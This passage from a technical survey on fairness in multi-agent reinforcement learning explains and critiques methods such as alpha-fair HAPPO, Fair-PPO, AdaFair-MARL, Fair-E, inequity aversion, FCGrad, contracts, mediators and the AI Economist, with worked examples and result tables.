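Two older methods use different parts of a network to train agents to be efficient and fair. The Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), which Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu published in 2019, gives each agent a controller and several sub-policies. One sub-policy pursues the agent's own reward, while the others explore fairer behaviour. The controller picks a sub-policy for a stretch of steps and then picks again. Its reward rises with the average reward across all agents and falls with departures from fairness. Agents can estimate that average by passing messages to their neighbours.

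FEN's designers thought a single policy would struggle to learn both goals. The drawback of their design is that the controller's reward depends on what each agent has earned so far. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* points out that such rewards break an assumption of Markov games, because the same action in the same state can bring a different reward later in the episode.

Zimmer and colleagues give each agent two sub-networks. One learns a self-oriented policy from the agent's own reward, and the other learns a team-oriented policy from a welfare function. Agents mostly use the self-oriented policy early in training, then gradually shift to the team-oriented one. This order makes sense because agents must be able to earn rewards before they can share them. The method works with several welfare functions, including alpha-fairness and the generalised Gini function, but its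 theoretical guarantees rely on idealised conditions, such as a concave objective.

### Steady improvement of a fair objective

The method in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* uses the weighted advantage directly. Agent i's weight is

1 / ( ν + Vᵢ(s₀) )^α

where Vᵢ(s₀) is its expected return from the episode's initial state, and ν is a small positive constant. In the experiments ν was 0.1, so with α = 1 no weight could exceed 10. The algorithm has to remember only the initial state instead of everyone's running totals. The agents then update one at a time in a random order, as in HAPPO.

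The theory uses a bound similar to MACPO's, in which a constant multiplies the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Because each agent can again keep its old policy, the fair objective never falls and converges over training. Every joint policy that training can settle on is a Nash equilibrium of the fair objective.

The equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can raise the team's welfare by changing its policy alone. Two agents might still raise it by changing their policies together. An agent might also increase its own return by ignoring the objective, as the first agent might in the running example.

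The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, positive rewards, exact calculations, and agents that see the full state and give every action at least a small probability. As with MACPO, the exact bound allows only tiny updates. With γ = 0.99, ν = 0.1, α = 1 and a largest advantage of 1, the constant in the bound is about 4.4 million per agent, compared with 39,600 in MACPO's. The practical algorithms, fair versions of HAPPO and its trust-region counterpart HATRPO, drop the constant and limit the policy change in the usual ways.

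The experiments used two simulated environments in which agents collect apples. In Common Harvest, apples regrow only if the agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, apples grow only while somebody cleans a river. The study reports its results as charts of the total number of apples and the Gini coefficient:

- In Common Harvest, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the ordinary ones and shared them more evenly. A higher α generally made the outcome fairer, except for the fair version of HAPPO with α = 1.5.
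- In CleanUp, a higher α again led to fairer outcomes, but the fair algorithms had almost no advantage in total apples.
- Fair MAPPO, an earlier algorithm based on α = 1 and without a convergence proof, matched the fair version of HATRPO in Common Harvest and seemed to do better than the new algorithms in CleanUp.

So the method with the convergence proof hasn't yet produced better results than a simpler one. The shaded ranges in the charts show how much each curve moved during training, not how much results varied across repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

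Training became unstable when α was above 1. The weights of successful agents shrank towards zero, which left the team dependent on its weakest learners. If one of these stopped exploring, the gradients became erratic. In CleanUp, the fair version of HATRPO with α = 1.5 used a trust region ten times smaller than that of the versions with a lower α.

### Penalising gaps between groups

Fair-PPO, from La Malfa and colleagues, protects groups instead of individual agents. It subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective when agents with a sensitive attribute do better or worse than the others. For demographic parity, the penalty is

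b × (gap in average return over the last episode) + f × (gap in the critic's average estimates for the current state)

Both gaps are absolute values. The weight b controls the backward-looking part, and f controls the forward-looking part. La Malfa and colleagues added the forward-looking part because past rewards can be a poor guide early in training or when chance plays a large role.

It isn't obvious from the formula how this penalty changes behaviour. Once an episode is over, the gap in returns is a fixed number, so its gradient is zero. The forward-looking part has a gradient, but that gradient acts on the critic, and may make the two groups' estimates more alike without making their outcomes more alike. The penalty can affect the policy more directly only if the implementation also uses it elsewhere, for example in the reward.

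La Malfa and colleagues tested 25 combinations of b and f in two environments. In Allelopathic Harvest, two teams compete to grow berries of their preferred colour, and half the agents in each team can move only every second turn. Agents with the fairest policies spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, while those with the least fair policies ate more berries. Fair-PPO and the method from Zimmer and colleagues reached similar combinations of fairness and reward. FEN had the smallest gap between slow and fast agents, but its agents ate berries until the supply ran out. Their average reward was far lower, and their rewards were less even overall.

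In HospitalSim, three agents route patients, send escorts and move doctors between wards. Each simulated day, 300 patients arrive. Fairness here is between patients with and without impaired mobility, who aren't learning agents.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward between patient groups | Gap per 100 patients treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.4 |
| Fair-PPO, b = 0.25, f = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.3 |
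| Fair-PPO, b = 0.5, f = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 7.7 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 5.3 |
| Zimmer and colleagues' method | 240.0 | 9.10 | 3.8 |

Fair-PPO had the smallest gap, but it also treated the fewest patients. A hospital that treats few people has less reward to distribute unevenly. The last column roughly corrects for this. After the correction, the ranking reverses and Zimmer and colleagues' method is the fairest.

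The comparison with PPO isn't reliable either. In a separate table on conditional statistical parity, PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day with the same fairness settings. If PPO's result can vary between 64 and 106, a fall to 69 under Fair-PPO may have little to do with fairness. All the methods also sent roughly half or more of the patients to the wrong ward, so none had learned the task well.

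### Keeping workloads within a limit

In *AdaFair-MARL*, the agents share one reward, so fairness concerns how many tasks each agent completes. The designer sets a threshold τ for Jain's index of the agents' workloads, and a Lagrange multiplier λ adjusts the reward at each step:

adjusted reward = r − λ (τ − Jain's index of the work done so far)

The designer therefore chooses a level of fairness instead of a penalty.

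The set of workloads that meet the threshold is convex, which means any mixture of two acceptable workloads is also acceptable. If the whole training problem were convex, the method could find the best policy within the limit. But workloads depend on a neural network's parameters in a more complicated way, so this guarantee doesn't cover the policies in the experiments.

Those experiments simulate a resuscitation. Three agents with different skills must fetch a board, place it under a patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths. All the methods build on QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' individual value estimates into one estimate for the team. The results are averages over five runs.

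| Method | Successful episodes | Jain's index of workloads | Episodes that met the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness penalty | 83% | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 87% | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 90% | 0.47 | – |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

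Without a penalty, the index was at its lowest possible value for three agents, so one agent did almost all the counted work. The strictest threshold nearly equalised the workloads, and the team succeeded slightly more often than without a penalty.

But the last two columns can't both describe the same workloads. If 99% of episodes reached an index of at least 0.75, the average would have to be at least 0.74, yet it is 0.67. Similarly, if every episode reached 0.65, the average couldn't be 0.64. The near-perfect compliance rates are therefore weak evidence that the constraint works. The higher average at τ = 0.85 is more convincing, and its difference from the fixed penalties was statistically significant.

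At that threshold, the multiplier rose to its cap of 20 and stayed there, which normally means that the agents keep breaking the limit. The way the method measures fairness may explain this. When the first task is completed, only one agent has done any work, so the index always starts at 0.33, however well the agents share the work later. If another agent completes the next task, the index rises to only 0.67. Discounting gives these early steps the most weight, so the multiplier can keep rising even if the agents have shared the work equally by the end of the episode.

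### Assigning goals by distance

A designer can also build fairness into the tasks that agents receive. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents to avoid obstacles while spreading out over as many goals as there were agents. Shorter trips are better for each agent, but some of them must take the distant goals.

Suppose robot 1 is 1 m from goal A and 5 m from goal B, while robot 2 is 5 m from A and 8 m from B. Sending robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B minimizes the total distance, with trips of 1 m and 8 m. A min-max assignment minimizes the longest trip instead, so it swaps the goals. Each robot then travels 5 m, and the total rises from 9 m to 10 m.

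During training, this kind of goal assignment determines each agent's reward, which decreases as the agent gets farther from its assigned goal. The agents also receive a fairness reward, equal to one divided by the coefficient of variation of the distances they have travelled so far, with a small constant to avoid division by zero. An agent with a nearby goal could increase the fairness reward by taking a detour, but the distance reward discourages that. After training, the agents choose their goals using local observations and messages from within their sensing range.

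Aloor and colleagues report that the agents reached almost all the goals. They were 21% fairer and 7% less efficient on average than agents trained on the most efficient assignments. They were also 5% fairer and 14% more efficient than agents trained on random assignments. Fairness is the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation, so a 21% rise in fairness corresponds to a fall of about 17% in the coefficient.

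### How one pursuer became the capturer

An unequal division of work can also develop without any difference in skill or starting position. In the pursuit study by Grupen and colleagues, three identical pursuers chased an evader that followed a fixed rule for steering away from them. The team received a reward of 50 for a capture and lost 0.1 at every step without one. Over 125,000 training episodes, Grupen and colleagues lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4, while the evader moved at 1.0, so that chasing it in a straight line stopped working and the pursuers had to cooperate.

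When each pursuer earned reward only for its own captures, the team's success rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. When all three shared the reward, they kept succeeding down to a speed of 0.5. They did this by specialising, with two driving the evader towards the third.

Nobody had assigned these roles. One pursuer probably made a few more captures early on by chance, and the other two learned to help it. The reward was shared, so they had no reason to take turns.

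Individual rewards didn't prevent inequality either. At speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, often only one pursuer still captured the evader. The others earned nothing, gradually stopped chasing effectively, and came to depend on the one that could still succeed.

#### Equal chances through equivariance

To remove the fixed roles, Grupen and colleagues made the joint policy **equivariant**, which means that if two pursuers swap positions, they also swap actions. They did this by giving all three pursuers the same network parameters, and called the method Fair-E. The proof that it leads to team fairness has three steps:

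1. Pursuers with the same parameters behave the same way in the same position, so swapping their positions swaps their actions.
2. The pursuers are physically identical, so the rest of the episode unfolds in the same way with the pursuers swapped.
3. Both starting arrangements are equally likely, so each pursuer has the same chance of making the capture.

With two pursuers, one starting in the north and the other in the south, the northern one might make 70% of the captures. If starting positions are random, each pursuer makes 70% when it starts in the north and 30% when it starts in the south, so both average 50%. But a pursuer that always started in the north would make 70%, even with identical networks. The guarantee of equal shares also fails if one pursuer is faster, and it covers only the average, not each episode.

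In the experiments, Fair-E spread the captures much more evenly. But its success rate fell sharply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9, while the specialised team kept succeeding. Grupen and colleagues say this is because Fair-E prevents pursuers from taking different roles.

That explanation may be too strong. Equivariance rules out roles that depend on identity, such as "pursuer 3 makes the capture", but not roles that depend on position, such as "the pursuer nearest the evader makes the capture". Training didn't find a good strategy of this kind at low speeds, but one may still exist.

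#### Trading some fairness for captures

A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network but penalises it for choosing a different heading from its teammates. For each pair of pursuers, the penalty is

1 − cos(difference between their headings)

The penalty is 0 for identical headings, 1 for headings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. A weight λ, fixed during training, sets how much the penalty counts.

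With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team gave up a little fairness to maintain its success rate at speeds as low as about 0.7. With λ = 0.9, it was about as fair as Fair-E but no more successful, and sometimes less so. With λ = 1, it did worse than Fair-E.

The trade-off between fairness and captures depended on the pursuers' skill, for which Grupen and colleagues used speed as a proxy. At speeds of 0.8 or higher, the team could become fairer with little or no loss in captures. Below that, the success rate fell quickly as λ rose. Fast pursuers can catch the evader in many ways, some of them fair, but slow pursuers have few strategies that work, and the ones they found relied on fixed roles.

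### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it tries to equalise | What it needs | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha-fair HAPPO and HATRPO | Agents' expected returns, to a degree set by α | Positive rewards, the full state and a value estimate for each agent | The exact version never lowers the fair objective and converges to an equilibrium |
| Fair-PPO | Average rewards of two groups | Group labels and group averages during training | None |
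| AdaFair-MARL | Completed tasks | A threshold and a count of each agent's tasks | Only if the training problem is convex |
| Fair navigation | Distance travelled | Goal assignments during training and local messages afterwards | None |
| Fair-E | Each agent's chance of earning the reward | Identical agents and interchangeable starting positions | Equal shares on average |

Fair-E has the simplest guarantee, which also applies to neural networks. But the guarantee doesn't cover how much the team earns, and it holds only for interchangeable agents, so it would be no use in the resuscitation task, where agents have different skills.

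A welfare function can handle different agents and takes efficiency into account, but the designer first has to put the agents' returns on a comparable scale. AdaFair-MARL avoids this by counting tasks, but two minutes of chest compressions may then count the same as picking up a mask. If the only concern is how to divide a fixed set of jobs, fair goal assignment is probably the easiest method to understand and check.

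### How much reward fairness costs

The obvious objection to fair training is that it lowers the team's total reward. In theory, no policy can have a higher total than the one that maximises the sum, so training for a different objective can only match that total or lower it. In the example with three agents and three joint policies, moving from returns of (12, 6, 3) to (9, 7, 4) lowers the total by 5%, and moving to (6, 6, 6) lowers it by 14%.

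The measured losses vary widely:

| Study | Change in fairness | Change in team performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha-fair learning, Common Harvest | Lower Gini coefficient in most cases | Slightly more apples |
| Alpha-fair learning, CleanUp | Fairer as α rises | Little difference |
| Fair-PPO, b = 0.25 and f = 0.5, against PPO | Gap 3% smaller | 0.1% fewer patients treated |
| Fair-PPO, b = 0.5 and f = 0.25, against PPO | Gap 22% smaller | 35% fewer patients treated |
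| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85, against no penalty | Jain's index up from 0.33 to 0.93 | Success rate up from 83% to 86% |
| Fair navigation, against efficient assignments | 21% fairer | 7% less efficient |
| Fair pursuit, speed of 0.8 or above, softer version | Fairer | Little or no loss |
| Fair pursuit, speed below 0.8, softer version | Fairer | Increasingly large loss |

Several fair methods matched or beat ordinary training on total reward, probably because ordinary training didn't find the policy with the highest total. That would make the results consistent with the theory. A penalty for unequal work, for example, may push idle agents to try tasks they would otherwise never have learned. This is a benefit, but a better algorithm for maximising total reward might do as well or better.

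A weak baseline can therefore hide how much fairness reduces performance. In HospitalSim, both FEN and the method of Zimmer and colleagues treated more than twice as many patients as PPO. PPO was clearly far from the best possible result, so comparing Fair-PPO with it doesn't show how much performance is lost to fairness. The navigation study measures this loss better because it compares fair training with training on assignments chosen to be as efficient as possible. A loss of 7% seems plausible when agents can swap similar tasks. The pursuit study suggests that the loss can be much larger when success depends on specialisation.

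The change in the total also understates how much individual agents can lose when rewards are shared more fairly. Moving from (12, 6, 3) to (9, 7, 4) lowers the total by only 1, but the first agent loses 3, a quarter of its return. That loss hardly matters to someone who owns all three agents, but someone who owns only the first would have good reason to train it differently.

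## Fair sharing among self-interested agents

When agents have different owners, each owner can train its agent on that agent's reward alone. A fair joint policy then lasts only if no agent gains by deviating from it.

Suppose three agents each have one unit that they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool doubles, and all three split it equally, whether or not they contributed. This is a small public goods game, which Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use to study self-interested agents. If cᵢ is 1 when agent i contributes and 0 when it doesn't, its reward is

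rᵢ = ⅔ (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − cᵢ

| Who contributes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 2 |
| Only agent 3 | ⅔ | ⅔ | −⅓ | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that contributes its unit gets back only ⅔, so each agent gains ⅓ by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore that nobody contributes. All agents then receive the same payoff, but the total payoff is the lowest in the table.

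Training all three agents on the total reward fixes this, because each contribution raises the total by 1. But an owner who goes back to training its agent on that agent's own reward can raise the agent's return from 1 to 1⅓ at the others' expense. Ivanov and colleagues therefore argue that maximising the total isn't enough for cooperation between self-interested agents. They want the outcome that maximises the total to be an equilibrium as well, and they found few methods that try to achieve this.

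### Cleanup and Harvest

Researchers usually test such methods on versions of Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple-picking games used in the alpha-fair learning experiments. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes five-agent versions in which each apple gives a reward of 1.

In **Cleanup**, apples grow in a field watered by a separate river. Waste collects in the river and slows apple growth. Once waste covers 40% of the river, no apples grow, and every episode starts in that state. An agent earns nothing for cleaning the river and is away from the field while the others pick apples.

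In **Harvest**, agents have to limit how fast they pick apples, but they don't have to do any unrewarded work. An apple is more likely to regrow if there are other apples nearby. With at least three nearby, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step, so it takes 20 steps on average. With one nearby, it takes an average of 200 steps, a fifth of the episode. With none, it never regrows. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but this can permanently empty a patch.

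Agents in both games can also fine each other. A fine costs the sender 1 and the target 50, as much as fifty apples.

Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas. They forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect, for example by removing an agent's ability to clean, and compared what cooperators and defectors earned. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach a good outcome in either game.

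### Aversion to inequality

One response is to change what an agent wants. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people often turn down unequal deals:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The agent maximises Uᵢ instead of its reward rᵢ. The weight α sets the penalty for having less reward than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

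With two agents that earn 10 and 6, the gap is 4:

- The agent that is ahead has a utility of 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.8.
- The agent that is behind has a utility of 6 − 5 × 4 = −14.

If the second agent fines the first, their rewards become −40 and 5. The second agent is then ahead by 45, and its utility is 5 − 0.05 × 45 = 2.75, far better than −14. It therefore benefits from fining, although the total reward falls from 16 to −35.

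A guilt weight of 0.05 is too small to change an agent's choice in the contribution game, but it can matter in Cleanup and Harvest, where the penalty accumulates. In the contribution game, an agent that keeps its unit while the others contribute is ahead by 1, so its utility is 1⅓ − 0.05, still more than the 1 it would get by contributing. Only a weight above ⅓ would change its choice. In Cleanup and Harvest, rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of reward that fade over time and subtract a penalty for the gap at every step. If a total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, a lead of one apple over everyone else reduces the agent's utility by 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1 before discounting, which cancels the gain from the apple.

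The two aversions had different effects:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike of being ahead | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement when all five had it |
| Dislike of being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead can close the gap by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. Groups of such agents reached a high total reward, with two of the five agents doing much of the cleaning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, the benefit disappeared. They concluded that the signal helps because it arrives immediately, whereas the damage from neglecting the river appears much later.

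In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind fined those who picked too much, and the apples lasted. But the group lost a large part of its gain to fines. When agents have no way to punish, envy does not help cooperation. In the contribution game, if agent 1 keeps its unit and agent 3 contributes, envy gives agent 2 one more reason to stop contributing. If agent 2 contributes, it gets 1 less than agent 1, so its utility is ⅓ − 2.5, or about −2.2. If it keeps its unit, its utility is about 0.64.

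The levelling-down problem appeared again in a separate two-player test, in which Hughes and colleagues gave the poorer player a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Agents penalized for being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so.

An owner has little reason to build guilt into an agent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and that guilt works only if nearly all agents have it. Both aversions also require each agent to see every other agent's rewards.

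### Following two gradients at once

Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes how the agent learns from them. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, which Woojun Kim and Katia Sycara published in August 2025, has each agent compute two policy gradients. One points towards a higher return for the agent itself and the other towards a higher average return for the group. Their method, FCGrad, combines the two as follows:

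1. If the gradients don't conflict, meaning that their inner product isn't negative, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them.
2. If they conflict and the agent earns less than the average, it follows its own gradient, after removing the part that would lower the average.
3. If they conflict and the agent earns more than the average, it follows the group's gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

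Suppose a policy has two parameters. The agent's own gradient is (3, −1) and the group's is (0, 2). They conflict because their inner product, −2, is negative. An agent that is behind moves along (3, 0), which raises its own return without affecting the group's average return. An agent that is ahead moves along (0.6, 1.8), which raises the average without affecting its own return.

Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind never lowers either return. They also claim that each agent's return converges to the average, so all agents end up with the same return. Both claims need qualifying.

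If an agent that is behind raises its own return and the average stays the same, the others' combined return must fall. The first result therefore protects only the agent that is updating. Kim and Sycara write that all agents' returns improve when everyone uses the method, but this doesn't follow.

The convergence claim assumes that conflicts keep occurring for as long as the returns are unequal, which Kim and Sycara admit may not hold in practice. The proof also assumes that the adjusted gradient stays away from zero, which fails when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This happens in the contribution game if each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of contributing. Raising that probability by a small amount lowers the agent's own return by a third of that amount and raises the average return by a third. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient therefore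 leaves zero, and the agent stops learning. If the three agents start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they stay there, with returns of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent that contributes least earns the most. Neural networks have many parameters, so exact opposition is much less likely, but near-opposition would still slow learning.

The experiments used games that Kim and Sycara deliberately made unequal. In Cleanup, two of the four agents always started near the waste. In Harvest, two of the four started near the apples. In a coin game for two agents, 15 out of 16 coins were green. Either agent gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour.

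The table shows Jain's index of the agents' returns, with results averaged over four random seeds.

| Training method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average return only | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Own return only | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Weighted mixture, ignoring conflicts | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| FCGrad | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

FCGrad also had the highest return for the worst-off agent in all three games. In Cleanup, its total return roughly matched that of agents trained only on the average return, where one agent had monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. Inequity aversion produced the most even returns in Harvest, but the agents collected little. It also failed in Cleanup, where Hughes and colleagues had found guilt so effective. The later FCGrad study used a different learning algorithm and fixed starting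 positions, which may explain the difference.

Simply mixing the two gradients produced most of the gain in evenness over training on the average return. Handling conflicts added 0.04 in Cleanup and 0.03 in Harvest, but it is hard to tell from four seeds how reliable those differences are.

The coin game also shows that making returns equal can greatly reduce their total. If each agent takes only coins of its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1 from every 16 coins. Each green coin that the red agent takes instead gives it 1 and lowers the green agent's return by 3, because the green agent loses the coin and receives a penalty of 2. If the agents collect every coin, their returns are equal when the red agent takes 3.5 of the 15 green coins. Each agent then earns 4.5, so the total falls from 16 to 9.

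FCGrad has the same weakness as inequity aversion when agents have self-interested owners. The convergence result assumes that every agent uses FCGrad, but an owner whose agent is ahead would do better to ignore the group's gradient. The agents also have to tell each other their rewards. An owner might report less than its agent earned, which would make the others look better off than they are and push them towards helping the group.

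### Gifts, incentives and contracts

Self-interested agents can still cooperate if they can transfer reward to each other. In the contribution game, when agent 2 contributes, it loses ⅓ and agent 1 gains ⅔. Agent 1 can therefore offer agent 2 slightly more than ⅓ to contribute, which leaves both better off.

A **gift** is the simplest form of payment. One agent hands over part of its reward, and the other owes nothing in return. If agent 1 pays regardless of what agent 2 does, agent 2 has no reason to contribute. If agent 1 pays only after seeing the contribution, agent 2 has to trust that the payment will come, because by then agent 1 already has its ⅔ and would rather keep all of it. In a repeated game, agent 2 can threaten to stop contributing if agent 1 stops paying, but it has no such threat in the last round.

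Agent 3 also gains ⅔ from agent 2's contribution and pays nothing. Agents 1 and 3 would therefore each prefer the other to pay, so the free-rider problem now applies to paying rather than contributing.

With **learned incentives**, an agent or an outside party learns which rewards to give other agents so that they behave better. Ivanov and colleagues point out that someone has to fund these rewards if they are real payments, and found that researchers working on learned rewards hadn't asked how small the payments could be. In the contribution game, the minimum is ⅓ per agent per round, or 1 for all three, while the gain from full cooperation is 3. An outside party could recover its costs by charging every agent a fee of ⅓. Many reward-shaping methods need no funding because the extra reward is only a number in the training code.

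A **contract** makes the payment automatic. Suppose all three agents sign an agreement that anyone who keeps its unit must pay the others a penalty of ½ in total. Keeping the unit is then worth 1⅓ − ½, or about 0.83, which is less than the 1 an agent gets by contributing. All three agents therefore contribute, and none has to pay the penalty.

Unlike a gift, a contract needs a way to transfer reward without the consent of the agent losing it, such as the simulator's code or, between companies, a deposit. It also needs a way to detect who broke the terms, which means recording who cleaned in Cleanup and judging whether an apple came from a patch that was already too thin in Harvest. If the monitor misjudges each agent 10% of the time, the penalty has to be at least 0.42 instead of 0.33, and honest agents are sometimes penalized.

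According to Ivanov and colleagues, Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues introduced contracts to multi-agent learning by letting one agent pay the others. The designer chose the condition for payment in advance, and the algorithm learned only the amount. In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues still considered learning both an open problem.

Contracts can also produce full cooperation with a very unfair split. Suppose the contract takes effect only if all three agents sign, and agent 1 writes it. The others earn 0 without a contract, so they should accept anything above that. Agent 1 could require everyone to contribute and then collect 0.9 from each of the others, for returns of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is still 3, and all three agents sign voluntarily and gain from the contract, but Jain's index is only 0.38.

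### Mediators that agents may join

Ivanov and colleagues instead train a central **mediator**, a separate learner that chooses actions for every agent that joins. Agents that stay out choose their own actions. The mediator has a policy for each possible group of members, so it can behave differently depending on which agents have joined.

A naive mediator maximises the total reward of its members. In the contribution game, it contributes on behalf of its members whenever there are at least two. With two members, each gets ⅓ and the outsider gets 1⅓. With three, each gets 1, so the third agent does better by staying out.

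To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints:

- An agent that joins must expect at least as much as it would get outside.
- An agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining.

Lagrange multipliers enforce both constraints, and a critic estimates what each agent would earn inside and outside the group. In the contribution game, the best policy for a two-member group under these constraints is for each member to contribute only 75% of the time. This lowers each member's expected return from ⅓ to 0.25, but it also lowers the outsider's from 1⅓ to 1, the same as it would get by joining.

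The table compares what the third agent gets if the other two take part in an arrangement.

| Arrangement | It takes part | It stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the total reward | 1 | 1⅓ |
| Contract that binds whoever signs | 1 | 1⅓ |
| Contract that takes effect only if all sign | 1 | 0 |
| Naive mediator | 1 | 1⅓ |
| Constrained mediator | 1 | 1 |

The contract that requires every agent to sign gives agents the strongest incentive to join, but one faulty or stubborn agent can block it. The constrained mediator still achieves some cooperation when an agent is missing.

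In the experiments, the difference between the two mediators grew with group size. Reward ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is full cooperation.

| Agents | Naive mediator: joined | Naive mediator: reward | Constrained mediator: joined | Constrained mediator: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 66% | 0.65 | 92% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.01 | 93% | 0.82 |

Without a mediator, the reward was close to 0 for every group size. With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute for two members 77% of the time, close to the theoretical 75%. Some agents still stayed out, perhaps because an agent in this position loses nothing by doing so. A slightly lower probability of contributing would give the agent a definite reason to join.

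In a version of the game with several rounds, the reward also depended on how long agents had to commit. With three agents, the constrained mediator reached a reward of 0.48 when agents could leave after every step and 0.99 when joining bound them for ten steps. Even the naive mediator reached 0.96 with the ten-step commitment. A longer commitment makes cooperation easier, but it also leaves an agent stuck with a mistake for longer.

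Ivanov and colleagues describe their mediator as fair because members expect to do at least as well as they would on their own. This standard sets a minimum for each agent but doesn't require an even split, so the unfair contract with returns of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would also meet it. The returns in their main game are equal because the agents are identical. Theory guarantees that a mediator can reach the best total in such symmetric games, but there is no such guarantee when agents differ. The constraints cover only one agent leaving at a time, and Ivanov and colleagues defer the problem of groups leaving together to future work.

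#### Choosing who leads

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi give their mediator a narrower power. It decides which agent leads at each step but doesn't act for any of them. Its objective is to raise the lowest return among them, and the agents must take part.

In one game, a leader that cooperates gets a reward of 2 and the follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and the follower loses 2. Over a four-step episode, an agent that always led and always defected would earn 12, and the other would lose 8. If the two agents lead twice each and always cooperate, both earn 6. The mediator keeps a record of past rewards and can withhold leadership from agents that have behaved selfishly.

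This works until the last step, when the leader has no later leadership to lose. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to move reward between agents at the end of the episode, up to the largest gap between any two rewards at that step. If the last leader defects, the gap is 5 and a full transfer would cut its reward from 3 to −2, so it does better to cooperate and keep 2.

Across five runs of each game, with two or four agents, the lowest return was higher under this mediator than when agents took turns, voted or had a fixed leader. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree. Without the final threat, the mediator did almost as well in some games, but leaders could defect at the end.

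The games are small, and the followers respond to the leader in a fixed, short-sighted way. An agent that would otherwise lead permanently would have no reason to accept the mediator, since its return would fall from 12 to 6.

### Learned taxes

Taxes rely even more on compulsion. In the AI Economist, a system that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, developed, a planner learns to set income tax rates while the agents learn how to earn. The system divides the revenue equally among all agents, so an agent with income z ends up with

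z − T(z) + (total tax) / N

where T(z) is the tax it owes. Take three agents with incomes of 12, 6 and 3 and a flat tax of 50%. The revenue is 10.5, so each gets 3.5 back and they end up with 9.5, 6.5 and 5. Jain's index rises from 0.78 to 0.93.

But the first agent may decide that extra work is no longer worthwhile. If its income falls to 8, the three agents end up with about 6.8, 5.8 and 4.3, and each has less than when the first agent earned 12. The planner has to find rates that share income without discouraging too much work.

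The main test is a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each episode has ten tax years, and the planner can change the tax rates at the start of each year. It can observe what agents own and trade, but not how skilled they are. To limit the non-stationarity caused by the planner and the agents learning together, Zheng, Trott and colleagues phased in labour costs and taxes, and exposed the agents to random tax rates before the planner began to learn in earnest.

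Low-skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while high-skilled agents learned to buy them and build. The baseline was a 2001 formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simpler economy where nobody's work affects anyone else's.

| Agents | Gain over Saez: utility, with more weight on low earners | Gain over Saez: equality × total income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
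| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the system, compares it with an economy without taxes. With the system, equality was 47% higher and total income 11% lower, so their product was about 31% higher.

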